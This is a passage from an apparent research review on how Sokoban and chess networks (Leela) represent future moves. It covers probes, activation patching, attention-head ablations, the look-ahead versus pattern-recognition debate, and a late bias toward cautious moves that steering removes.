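Bush and colleagues tried to train probes to predict the agent's action exactly one to ten steps ahead, but this failed. The probes did only slightly better than probes on the raw board, even though they could read a whole layer and had 10,240 parameters, 64 times as many as the smallest square-by-square probes. The network seems to store its plan by location on the board, without a readable record of when each action will happen. The locations don't always determine the order of actions, because the plan may contain several routes without showing which the agent will follow first.

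### Plans that grow with computation

Bush and colleagues studied how the map forms by making the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. They decoded the map after every tick and compared it with what the agent later did. The match improved over these ticks for both concepts and in all three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same in their network, where the decoded box routes also grew longer. The improvement continued across the three ticks within a single step, so it does not depend on the agent moving or the board changing.

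The score measures agreement with the agent's later behaviour, not the quality of the plan. A network that gradually settled on a bad route would also score higher with every tick. But the extra ticks also help the agent solve more levels, so at least some of the plans must improve.

Bush and colleagues built simple levels in which they could watch individual routes appear. Some routes grow from a box towards a goal, while others grow backwards from a goal until they reach a box. In one level, a route growing forwards from the bottom right box joins another that has grown backwards from the top right goal. In another, the network builds a whole route from goal back to box between the first and fifth ticks. The network can also extend several routes in the same tick, because its convolutions update the whole board at once.

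The decoded routes can change as well as grow. In one level, the first route took a box down a corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box and its goal. Over the following ticks, a longer route replaced it. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, a new route appeared in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall, which opened a shorter route, the plan switched to that route in three of five examples. Routes from boxes to goals also formed in levels where the researchers had removed the agent, although some of these routes later disappeared.

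Another experiment connects the growth of routes to the agent's choices. Each level has a corridor with a box and a goal at the far end, and another box and goal side by side at the entrance. Pushing the entrance box onto the entrance goal earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels with two-square corridors without extra thinking steps, but needed three thinking steps to solve at least half of those with 14-square corridors. In the longest corridors, the decoded agent route at first led straight into the entrance box, while another route grew backwards from the far end. Once that second route reached the entrance, the plan changed to pushing the entrance box out of the way.

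Bush and colleagues say the process resembles parallelised bidirectional search. The corridor levels give good evidence that routes grow step by step and that their growth affects what the agent does. The other examples are hand-picked, so they show what can happen but not how often. Local rules for extending and erasing routes, like those described in the previous section, could produce the same examples without the network comparing complete alternatives.

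### Decodable information and used information

Sokoban is deterministic, so the same action in the same position always has the same result. If the agent also follows a fixed policy and always takes its preferred action, its present state determines its whole future. If s is the state, including the network's memory, π is the policy and f is the rules of the game, then aₜ = π(sₜ) and sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ), and repeating these two steps gives every later action. Much the same holds in a forcing chess puzzle, where the opponent's replies are nearly fixed too.

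An agent's moves could therefore be predictable even if it has no plan. For example, a Sokoban program might always walk towards the nearest box and push it if it can. Anyone with a copy of the program and the board could work out where it will be in 50 steps, although nothing in the program represents that future position. A powerful enough probe could do the same from activations that merely copied the board. Successful decoding is informative only if the probe is too simple to compute the future moves from the board, which is why the controls matter.

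Testing on new puzzles and levels shows that the probes did not just memorise answers. The random copy of Leela shows that the architecture and probe cannot reach 92% accuracy without training the network, so something Leela learned makes the 3rd move easy to read. The raw-board probes show that the Sokoban labels do not follow from simple cues near each square. The one-square version of this control is weak, because every empty floor square gives the probe the same input. The 3 × 3 version is fairer and still falls far short. The failed timetable probes may be the most informative control. The present state determines the agent's action five steps later just as fully as it determines the route, yet a simple probe can barely read that action. This shows that the routes are easy to decode because the network stores them in a convenient form, not just because the future is predictable.

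None of these controls rules out that a probe relies on something correlated with the future move. In some chess puzzles, the 3rd move is already legal in the starting position, so Leela scores it as a candidate for the current turn. A probe might detect that Leela rates a square highly for a rook now, even if Leela doesn't represent a rook moving there later. The drop in accuracy at the last layer is some evidence against this explanation. Leela computes its scores for all current moves from that layer's activations, so information about highly rated current moves should still be there.

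The controls also cannot show that the network uses the information the probe reads. In Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban experiments, for example, the F1 scores for boxes and for the agent were only 14 points apart. But when the researchers edited the activations to change each probe's prediction, the agent's behaviour followed the edit in 49.3% of cases for boxes and 7.1% for the agent's own direction. The 7.1% figure does not prove that the network ignores the agent's route, since an edit to one square leaves contradictory information on the others.

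## Interventions on future moves in the chess network

The probes show that Leela's activations contain the 3rd move of a forcing line. To test whether Leela uses this information to choose the 1st move, Jenner and colleagues changed its activations on single squares or cut links between squares, then measured how far the correct move's probability fell. These interventions don't depend on the probes. A large effect shows that something on a square matters, but showing that it represents a future move takes further argument.

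### Choosing the puzzles and the altered positions

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500, or 2.5%. They discarded most of the others because the weak network, a small convolutional network called Little Demon 2, assigned too high a probability to one of the player's moves. In the forum post presenting the work, Jenner recalls that early experiments on ordinary tactical puzzles gave noisy results and often small effects, and suspects that pattern matching was enough to solve many of those puzzles. Once the researchers removed the easy ones, the same effects appeared more reliably. They chose the cut-offs by inspecting a few puzzles, without tuning them to the results, but they adopted the filter after seeing how weak the early results were. The effect sizes therefore apply to positions chosen because look-ahead should matter there.

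The researchers also used only puzzles that Leela solved, because they needed to know which line to look for. Each puzzle has only one right line, but when Leela fails, it may represent any of many wrong ones. Sandmann and colleagues later repeated the analyses on puzzles that an intermediate layer solves but the final output gets wrong.

Activation patching also requires an altered copy of each position. For every puzzle, a program generated a few hundred candidates, each with one small change: an extra pawn, a missing pawn, or another piece on a different square. It kept a candidate only if it met three conditions:

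- Leela's probability for the original best move falls below 10%. Otherwise there is no reason to expect patching to have an effect.
- The weak network's log odds for that move fall by no more than 0.2. A larger fall often means that the move has become bad for an obvious reason, such as an enemy pawn attacking the square where the piece lands.
- Leela's estimate of the position (its probability of winning minus its probability of losing) rises by no more than 0.1. This excludes changes that merely create a much better move, such as the capture of a misplaced queen.

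From the remaining candidates, the program picked the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least. It measured the change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the weak network's probabilities in the original and altered positions, and M is the average of the two, the divergence is

½ Σ P(a) log(P(a)/M(a)) + ½ Σ Q(a) log(Q(a)/M(a))

where both sums run over the moves a. It is zero when P and Q are identical.

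In the puzzle described earlier, where White sacrifices a knight on g6 to mate with a rook on h4, the altered square is h6, between h4 and the black king on h8. A piece on h6 would block the mating check, so the sacrifice would just lose a knight. In the altered position, Leela's output shifts sharply away from the sacrifice, while the weak network's output barely changes.

### Patching one square at a time

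The researchers patched the activations on one square after one layer at a time, and covered every square and every layer.

In the knight puzzle, the most important square is h6 in early layers, h4 in middle layers, and g6 in late layers. The design of the experiment and the network explains h6 and g6. The inputs differ only at h6, so any difference must start there. The policy network computes a move's score from its source and target squares alone, so late changes on g6 directly affect the knight move's score. But h4 is neither the source nor the target of the knight move, and nothing in the architecture makes it important. It matters in this position because the rook will land there two turns later.

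The same sequence appears in the averages over all the puzzles. After layer 10, patching the 3rd move's target square lowers the log odds of the correct move by 1.88. A move with a probability of 50% has log odds of ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. Subtracting 1.88 and converting back gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^1.88) = 1 / (1 + 6.55) ≈ 0.13

so the probability falls from 50% to 13%. The same reduction takes a move from 90% to 58%, which would leave it as Leela's first choice.

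For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves. These maxima averaged 0.55, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 37%. The comparison is strict because it sets one square chosen in advance against whichever of the 61 had the largest effect.

The effect averages 1.88 but varies between puzzles. In *38.3*, a podcast interview, Filan (2024) asked Jenner how large an effect has to be to support the explanation. Jenner answered that the effects are large where they occur but inconsistent. A small intervention often lowers the best move's probability from 50% or 60% to about 10%, but in some puzzles it has no effect. The team looked at some of these puzzles by hand and could explain the missing effect in many cases, but Jenner conceded that this might not persuade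 a reader.

The opponent's 2nd move shows no comparable effect. According to the forum post, one attention head seems to attend to the opponent's likely moves, but the team never tested this systematically. The squares pieces start from also matter little. Cruz split sacrifice puzzles by whether their starting squares coincided with other squares in the line and found no significant difference between the groups. Leela seems to store information about a move mainly on the square where the piece will land.

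In the published version of their paper, Jenner and colleagues repeat the interventions, this time measuring the effect on Leela's estimate of its winning chances, and find similar results. This check is useful but adds little independent evidence, because Leela computes the estimate and the move probabilities from the same 15 layers.

### A link from the 3rd move to the 1st

Information stored at h4 can affect the knight move only if it reaches g6 or the knight's starting square. To find out how it gets there, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the network's 360 attention heads in turn. Patching L12H12, the head they modelled their probe on, had a much larger average effect than patching any other head.

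Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention entries, numbers that set how much information passes from one square to another. In 29.8% of the puzzles, L12H12's largest entry was the one from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's (h4 to g6 in the example). The paper describes this as moving information "backward in time", since it goes from a later move to an earlier one.

They then set that single entry to zero and left the rest of the network unchanged. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, which is enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million attention entries, so most interventions this small would not be expected to change its choice of move.

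The result also fits the patching experiment. The 3rd move's square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the 1st move's square dominates after layer 12, where L12H12 would carry information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st's. But L12H12 can't be the whole mechanism, because cutting the link lowered the log odds by less than 1.5 in most puzzles. In those puzzles, Leela either has other routes for the same information or doesn't depend on it.

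### Heads that follow the moves of a piece

To work out what a rook on h4 would achieve, a network also has to connect h4 with the squares the rook would attack from there. Leela has heads suited to this, such as knight heads, in which each square draws mainly on the squares a knight's move away. The researchers inspected random positions and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers.

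According to the published version, they left out the other pieces for practical reasons. The puzzles contain few king moves. Pawns capture differently from how they advance, and different heads seem to handle the two kinds of move. Leela has at most a handful of queen heads, perhaps because it combines rook and bishop heads instead.

The researchers tested whether these heads help compute the consequences of the 3rd move. In the heads that match the piece making that move, they zeroed every entry carrying information out of the move's target square, except the entry leading to the piece's starting square. This was meant to let Leela represent the move but not its effects. In the knight puzzle, it would cut everything that the 29 rook heads carry out of h4, except to the rook's starting square, d4. The knight puzzle only illustrates the method, and the test used puzzles whose solutions continue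 past the 3rd move, so that there were still consequences to compute.

In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. Cutting the same links in heads for other pieces, or links from a random square, had only a small effect. The damage therefore depends on both the square and the type of piece that will stand there.

This doesn't show that the piece-movement heads are six times as important as L12H12, because the interventions differ in size. For a rook move, the piece-movement intervention removes 63 entries in each of 29 heads, or 1,827 in total, while the L12H12 experiment removes one. The piece-movement heads probably also have simpler uses, such as registering which pieces currently attack each other. Removing the entries could disrupt those uses too, although the controls suggest that general disruption is not the main cause of the effect.

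### Sacrifices and other kinds of puzzle

In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent replies by moving to the same square as the first move, usually to take a sacrificed piece, so the averages above mostly describe one kind of tactic.

Jenner and colleagues report separate results for the remaining 17% of puzzles, about 3,800. Patching still shows the same sequence of important squares, and the piece-movement heads still matter, though the effects are weaker. But the L12H12 result reverses. Zeroing the link from the 3rd move's square to the 1st does less damage than zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries. The researchers note that this compares one entry with thousands, but on the full set the single entry had the larger effect. They suggest that L12H12 may do a different and less important job in these positions. Cutting the link from the 3rd move's square to the 2nd move's had even less effect.

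Cruz extended this comparison with the puzzle patterns introduced earlier, in which a repeated digit means a move lands on a square already used. The table gives the results for puzzles with three moves.

| Pattern | What happens | Effect of patching the 3rd move's square | Heads with the clearest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player continues elsewhere | Largest | L12H12 |
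| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | Intermediate | None stands out |
| 122 | The player captures the piece with which the opponent replied | Smallest | None stands out |
| 111 | All three moves land on one square | Cannot be separated from the 1st move's | L11H10 and L11H13 |

The largest effect for any head was an average reduction of 0.73 log odds, for L12H12 in 112 puzzles. Even within that group, L12H12's link matters most when the 3rd move gives checkmate. L12H17 also carries information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's, mainly in longer puzzles that don't end in mate. Cruz could not establish what L11H10 and L11H13 do, because cutting their links between the squares of the line had little effect.

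A similar order holds for later moves. The effect of patching the 5th move's square depends on which of the 3rd, 4th and 5th moves share a square. The effect is strong in 11223 puzzles, where the opponent captures the piece that made the 3rd move and the player then moves to a different square. It is moderate in 11234 puzzles, where all three moves go to different squares, and barely visible in 11233 puzzles, where the 5th move captures the piece that made the 4th. For the 7th move, the effects are small and the order is less clear.

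L12H12 also takes part in these longer lines. In 11223 puzzles, it carries information from the 5th move's square to the 3rd move's square and directly to the 1st move's. Cruz concludes that Leela uses similar mechanisms for moves at different distances. There are exceptions, such as 12334 puzzles, where the rule predicts that L12H12 should mainly carry information from the 5th move's square, but it carries information from the 3rd move's. Cruz's minimum group size was 50 puzzles, so some of the irregularities may come from small samples.

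L12H12 also links the 5th move directly to the 1st. A conventional calculation would pass the result of the 5th move back to the 3rd, and then the updated result back to the 1st, but a single head in a single layer can't perform those two steps in sequence. L12H12 seems to collect information from several relevant squares at once, although earlier layers may already have combined the moves.

### Look-ahead or recognition of tactical motifs

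A reader who replied to the forum post by Jenner and colleagues offered another explanation of the knight puzzle. A network could learn from many examples that sacrificing a knight on g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn that the sacrifice fails if a black bishop on d2 can retreat to h6 or a black knight on g2 guards h4. The reader calls this multi-move pattern recognition and says the sacrifice is familiar enough to play instantly in a fast game.

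A network of this kind would also need information about h4 to choose a move to g6, so removing that information would damage its choice, as it damages Leela's. The reader therefore argues that these methods cannot tell the two explanations apart, even in principle, because both require the same information and differ only in how the network computes it.

According to the reader, a pattern recogniser and a network that looks ahead differ mainly in how they generalise. If the training data never included a bishop dropping back to h6 to block this mate, a pattern recogniser might have circuits that detect that the bishop can reach h6, but it would not have learned that this refutes the sacrifice. A network that looks ahead would play through the moves and find the block.

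Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between the two. A network might learn the block only for a rook on h4, for a rook anywhere on the h-file, or for rook checkmates in general. It might also learn it for bishop checkmates, or even for attacks that trap a queen instead of a king. Jenner places Leela somewhere in the middle. It probably does not run a fully general algorithm on top of its move predictions and evaluations, but its attention heads seem to serve the same purpose in a broad range of positions. The reader was not persuaded and answered that this is still a pattern, though a broad one.

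The patching result fits both explanations. Jenner told Filan that the 3rd move's square probably doesn't matter merely because it is heuristically important, since patching it has a larger average effect than patching the most important other square in each position. This is a good argument against the idea that busy squares matter in general, but a weaker one against the motif explanation, which predicts that the most important square will be the one where the next piece has to land.

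Comparing Leela with the weak network also doesn't show whether Leela looks ahead or has stored more rare motifs and their exceptions. With 390,000 parameters, the weak network has little capacity for either, so a puzzle that it fails and Leela solves could require look-ahead or stored motifs. The altered positions don't settle the question, since a larger store of exceptions would also make Leela sensitive to a piece on h6.

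Some of the results fit motif recognition fairly well. L12H12 matters much less when the opponent's reply isn't a capture on the square of the 1st move, whereas a general look-ahead procedure should work in much the same way in both cases. Its stronger role in checkmates and its direct link from the 5th move to the 1st also suggest a component specialised for certain kinds of combination. These results count against a single general look-ahead circuit, but they don't exclude look-ahead, because a network could learn different circuits for different kinds of line.

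Other results are harder to explain by motifs. The important link in L12H12 connects whichever squares the 1st and 3rd moves land on, not just h4 and g6, across puzzles with different pieces in different parts of the board. The damage from cutting piece-movement heads depends on which piece will make the 3rd move. The order that Cruz found for the 3rd move is largely the same for the 5th. If Leela stored each motif separately, there would be little reason for one head to matter in so many of them, or for the same rule to hold two turns later.

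The motif explanation can account for these findings if the motifs are very general, such as "give up a piece, let the opponent take it, then strike elsewhere", and share circuits that compute where each piece can go. But if a network fills in such a template with the squares and pieces of a new position and checks whether the final strike works, it is using information about possible future moves to choose its present one. That meets this report's definition of look-ahead, though it would still fall short of the general procedure the reader has in mind. Cruz acknowledges that the results cannot settle whether Leela truly plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

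### Evidence from features and unfamiliar positions

Later work has found components in related networks that could be part of either explanation. *Chessformer* studies Maia-3, a network trained to predict human moves, and describes features (recurring patterns of activation) that correspond to forks and pins. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* breaks the computation of BT4, a newer Leela network, into features and checks some of them against hand-written rules.

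One BT4 feature marks the squares that the player's knight can reach. Another marks squares where an enemy rook or queen could give check after two moves, even if up to two pieces are in the way. The second feature matched its rule in 98.3% of the sampled activations, but was active on only 39.5% of the squares that satisfied the rule. Although the rule describes a possible future check, applying it requires only the positions of the pieces and how they move. A network could therefore use such a feature as one condition for recognizing a motif or as one step in a look-ahead, and finding the feature doesn't show which.

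Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter network and tested it on positions very different from its training data. It consistently chose legal moves and found good moves in unfamiliar puzzles. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, it adapted its strategy to some extent but played worse than programs with explicit search. The network had therefore learned more than a collection of familiar positions, though its skill transferred less well than search does. However, this network was not Leela, and it could have found good moves in new puzzles by using broad patterns rather than look-ahead.

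The reader proposed a sharper test as a thought experiment. One network would learn both to choose moves and to predict whether a position leads to a forced checkmate, with one motif removed from the checkmate examples but kept in the move examples. A network that looks ahead could follow its own predicted moves to the mate, while a pattern recogniser would have had no training examples connecting that motif with a forced mate. Jenner expected the checkmate prediction to generalise anyway if the motif was narrow, because both outputs would share most of their computation. Jenner was much less sure about a broad motif, such as every back-rank mate.

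The case would also be stronger if giving Leela a different future move made it change its present move to suit. Jenner told Filan that the team had no such result. Subtracting the direction that a probe uses to read the 3rd move often harmed Leela's play, but so did random changes to the activations. Cruz's experiment on puzzles with two good lines comes closer, since disrupting one line often shifted probability towards the other. The interventions by Jenner and colleagues show that Leela chooses worse moves without information about future moves, but not that a different plan would lead to a different choice.

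The results are also weak evidence of how often Leela looks ahead in a normal game. In the forum discussion, Jenner reports that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in ordinary positions. In the interview, Jenner guessed that Leela always does some look-ahead, but that heuristics often determine the move without it, in which case removing the look-ahead has no effect. Evidence of look-ahead was surprisingly easy to find, although Leela's algorithm remained largely unknown. Jenner had expected at the start of the project that finding evidence of search would require understanding the algorithm.

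## When the chess network finds the right move and plays another

Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that Leela solves, so their results can't show what happens when the look-ahead mechanism and the final choice of move conflict. Sandmann and colleagues studied the same network and found thousands of puzzles where an intermediate layer ranks the correct move first but the final output ranks a different move first. They call these forgotten puzzles.

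### Reading a move from every layer

Their method is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), a study of a different chess network, describes it as decoding an intermediate layer "as if it were the finished product". Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running list of numbers instead of replacing the list, so the list keeps roughly the same format throughout. A researcher can therefore pass the list from an early layer straight to the part of the network that produces the output, skipping the remaining layers.

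In Leela, skipping layers is harder than in most current language models, because Leela also normalises the running list itself, twice in every layer:

h′ = LN(αh + attention(h))

h″ = LN(αh′ + feed-forward(h′))

Here h is a square's list when it enters the layer, h″ is the list when it leaves, and α is a constant of about 2.34. LN (layer normalisation) rescales a list to a standard average and spread, then multiplies each number by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. To read layer k, Sandmann and colleagues set the attention and feed-forward outputs of all later layers to zero but kept the normalisations and their learned factors. They removed the learned constants, which changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. They then passed the lists for all 64 squares through Leela's unaltered policy head, the final part that scores the moves.

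This procedure has no trained parts. Some variants of the logit lens train a translator for each layer to reproduce the final output, which would tend to remove the disagreements the researchers wanted to find.

The researchers played the readings against each other from 200 openings, always using each reading's highest-ranked move. They number the layers from 0, so layer 13 is the second to last and the output comes after layer 14.

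| Reading taken after | Input | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 351 | 609 | 993 | 1,082 | 1,117 | 1,356 | 1,670 | 2,268 |

Playing strength rises quickly up to layer 5, stays near 1,000 Elo through the middle layers and then more than doubles. By the Elo formula, the full network should score about 97% against a player using the layer 13 reading. Lichess bots that played from these readings showed the same late jump. The middle layers may contain more than their ratings reflect, because the policy head was trained only on the last layer's activations and may decode earlier layers incorrectly.

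The late gain comes from changes in how the network ranks moves, not from growing confidence in a choice it has already made. On 10,000 positions from computer games, the entropy of the move probabilities, which measures how widely they are spread, stayed roughly constant from layer to layer, while the order of the moves changed a great deal. The researchers compared each layer's ranking with the final one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. τ was negative in early layers, stayed low until about layer 12 and then rose sharply.

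One puzzle that Leela solves shows how much the ranking of moves can change between layers. Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3 and then mating with a rook on h6. The early layers mostly rank captures highest. The knight move ranks first at layer 6 with 27%. At layers 9 and 10 it falls behind a queen check that just loses the queen, but it ranks first again at layer 11. At layer 12 the immediate rook move to h6 leads with 52%. At the output, the knight move has 88%.

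### Forgotten puzzles

Because preferences change this much, some layers will rank the correct move first and later ones will rank it lower. To collect such cases, Sandmann and colleagues selected hard, forcing lines from the 900,000 Lichess puzzles, using the same method as Jenner and colleagues. They kept a puzzle if the correct first move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not at the output. Leela also had to assign more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played, which showed that it could follow the combination after it had begun.

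The filters left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solves, or roughly one forgotten puzzle for every three solved. Four other Leela networks of various sizes and generations also forget solutions.

The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, compared with about a quarter of the puzzles Leela solves in a general collection, and 45.6% of forgotten puzzles end in checkmate. The solution's first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of them, but Leela prefers a quiet move in 68.3%.

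In one of them, Black can give up the queen on f1 and mate with a rook on d1 after White recaptures. The table gives the probability of five queen moves at selected layers.

| Queen move | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes f1 (correct) | 45.7% | 47.9% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Takes h2 | 23.8% | 31.0% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
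| Takes g3 | 15.0% | 12.3% | 6.3% | 2.3% | 11.0% | 0.2% |
| To c8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| To d7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

Leela ends up retreating the queen to c8, which loses. Stockfish rates every move except the sacrifice as leaving Black more than four pawns behind.

Other reversals are less drastic. In another puzzle, a winning rook sacrifice falls from 88% at layer 10 to 12% at the output, but the two rook moves that replace it keep the game about level. In a third, a queen sacrifice that forces mate gets 35.99%, just behind a pawn move at 36.12%. The label "forgotten" covers both this near-tie and the drop from 88% to 6%.

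Leela's value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it rates the position after the correct move above the position after Leela's preferred move. In the puzzle position itself, before either move, its estimates average only 21.6% for a win, 42.1% for a draw and 36.3% for a loss. After the correct move, the average for a win is 75.6%. Neither of Leela's two outputs indicates a clear win before the correct move is played, so the higher rating afterwards doesn't show that Leela had identified the win and rejected it.

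A standard relation, the Bellman equation, accounts for this. If π(m|s) is the probability of playing move m in position s, and V is the expected result for the player to move at s, then

V(s) = Σ π(m|s) · V(s after m)

A position's value is the average value of the positions its moves lead to, weighted by how likely the player is to choose each move. When the researchers computed this average from Leela's own move probabilities, they got a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the value head's 21.6%. More than half of the 23.0% came from the correct move, to which Leela gives an average probability of 16.9%. The low estimate fits a player who usually misses the win.

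### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

Leela might forget these solutions because its look-ahead fails in such positions. To check, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three main tests by Jenner and colleagues with one change. In the original tests, an altered position qualified if it lowered the correct move's probability below 10%. That probability is often already below 10% in forgotten puzzles, so Sandmann and colleagues instead required the move's log odds to fall by at least 1.

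All three tests gave patterns similar to those on solved puzzles, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. Patching the 3rd move's target square again had an outsized effect in the middle and late layers. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suited to this test, the effect exceeded the 95th percentile of effects from patching a random square. Cutting the link in head L12H12 from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's again did disproportionate damage. In the queen sacrifice on f1, cutting this link lowered the correct move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Two of the heads that Cruz had examined, L11H10 and L11H13, showed no visible effect, but L12H17 and another head, L13H3, behaved like L12H12.

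Probes decoded the third move with 79% accuracy on the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Part of this gap may be because the forgotten puzzles are harder rather than because look-ahead is weaker, since probes on a network with random weights also did worse on them.

These tests show that information about the 3rd move is present and affects the correct move's probability, but not that look-ahead put the correct move in first place at the intermediate layer. A simpler explanation could be that the layer favours forcing moves, which would often put the correct move first because nearly all the solutions are captures, checks or sacrifices. Readings are also taken after the input and after each of 14 layers, so the correct move has many chances to rank first in each puzzle.

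In one puzzle, the correct move, a queen sacrifice on f1, already leads after layer 0 along with three other queen captures, long before L12H12 has carried any information between squares. A general preference for captures would explain that early lead. But at layer 12, the correct capture rises to 88% while the main alternative, the capture on h2, falls from 23% to 3%. A general preference for captures or checks wouldn't separate these two moves, since both are captures that give check. In this puzzle, a crude heuristic may have favored several captures early on, and look-ahead may then have selected the correct one.

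Sandmann and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that shallow heuristics are not the whole explanation. The first is that the correct move often loses its lead late. In an earlier version of their paper, which used 7,901 forgotten puzzles, the correct move still led after the last layer's attention stage in 62.8% of them, so only the final feed-forward stage could have displaced it. A lead that lasts this long is less likely to be a passing guess from an early layer, although a preference for forcing moves could also persist.

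The second kind of evidence is more direct. The researchers took puzzles in which the correct move still ranked first at layer 13, cut the look-ahead links, and counted how often the move lost first place. As a control, they cut the strongest other link in each head.

| Links cut | Puzzles tested | Correct move loses first place | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| L12H12 | 2,068 with a clear patching effect | 29.9% | 5.8% |
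| L12H12 and L13H3 | The same 2,068 | 44.4% | 7.5% |
| L12H12 and L13H3 | All 3,781 | 32.2% | 8.4% |

In these puzzles, the intermediate answer often depends on a link from the 3rd move's square to the 1st, which a simple preference for checks and captures wouldn't need. The figures are lower bounds, because the same information may also reach the 1st move's square by other routes. But the test covers only the 3,781 puzzles in which the correct move lasted until layer 13. Cutting both links changed the leading move in about 1,220 of them, or 14% of all forgotten puzzles, and the control suggests that some of those changes were incidental. Look-ahead evidently contributes to many of the forgotten solutions. Heuristics could still explain the rest, particularly where the correct move led only in early layers.

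### A late preference for safe play

To find out what displaces the correct move, the researchers measured what kinds of position each layer's choices lead to. They borrowed their measures from Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the engine that evaluated positions with handwritten terms such as king safety and threats against pieces. If c(s) is the value of one term in position s, and π(m) is the probability a layer gives to move m, the layer's preference for that term is

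Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(s after m) − c(s)]

which is the average change in the term when moves follow that layer's probabilities. Across 10,000 positions from computer games, early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent and exposure of the opponent's king. Late layers put increasing weight on the safety of the player's own king and on reducing the opponent's threats.

This shift coincides with a gain of more than 1,000 Elo points, so it may be mostly good chess. To test whether it also causes forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues steered the network, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations. For each Stockfish term they calculated which direction in the activations most increases the final output's preference for that term, and averaged it over positions and squares to get a direction v of length 1. They then changed every square's activations at one layer:

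h_new = h + α · n · v

where n is the average length of that layer's activation lists and α sets the strength and sign of the push. A negative α weakens the preference.

The best single setting, α = −0.5 at layer 13, reduced the weight on countering the opponent's threats. On a general collection of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that the unsteered network had failed and failed 129 that the unsteered network had solved, which raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.5%. Because the researchers had chosen the setting on this collection, they also tested it on the forgotten puzzles outside the collection, where it recovered 71.7%.

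The choice of setting barely inflates the result. When the researchers repeatedly chose the term, layer and strength on one half of the general collection and tested them on the other, the average solve rate was 92.3%. Fifty random directions helped much less. Steering at layer 2 towards exposing the opponent's king worked nearly as well, at 92.1%. In the forgotten puzzles that it recovered, the correct move's probability stayed close to its usual values through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds came in the final layer, so even this early steering seems to work mainly by weakening the late override.

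The results show that steering the network away from cautious play is enough to restore most of the lost solutions. They are weaker evidence that the network contains a preference for safety itself, because the winning move in a tactical puzzle is usually forcing, so any push towards forcing moves should raise the solve rate. An earlier version of the paper reports that steering also solved 33.5% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so it does more than uncover answers the network had already reached.

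Sandmann and colleagues tested whether their terms merely stand in for types of move. They measured how well each of 31 Stockfish terms picks out captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Terms that do this well tended to steer somewhat better, with correlations of about 0.4. But three of the four safety terms steered clearly better than this relationship predicted, especially the term for the opponent's threats. The fourth, the player's own king safety, did only slightly better than predicted. The researchers count a reluctance to sacrifice and a preference for quiet moves as part of "safe play" anyway, and the evidence for it under that broad definition is good.

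Stockfish's terms are also only stand-ins, since they describe the position one move later in categories that people wrote for a conventional engine, and Leela may represent danger quite differently. The researchers have not identified how the network implements its bias toward cautious moves, and they ran the look-ahead and steering tests on forgotten puzzles in only one network.

### The training target

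Training might have taught Leela to avoid these sacrifices, if the search it learned to imitate avoided them too. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running that search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings that produced the network's training data. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, and ranked that move first in 99.4% of the puzzles. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed Leela towards the sacrifice.

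The layer that replaces the sacrifice with another move still helps the network imitate search in other positions. The table gives the average cross-entropy between each reading and the search's visit shares. Training minimises this cross-entropy.

| Reading | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 13 | 1.716 | 1.026 |
| Output | 2.223 | 0.523 |

The last layer makes the fit worse on forgotten puzzles and better on solved ones by almost the same amount. Solved puzzles are nearly three times as common, so the average over both sets improves from about 1.21 to 0.98 (lower is better). The comparison favours the last layer somewhat, because its own answers determine which puzzles count as solved. It still shows how training could preserve a preference that is wrong in thousands of puzzles, since the same weights serve every position and caution that helps in most of them can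 outweigh a correct calculation in a few.

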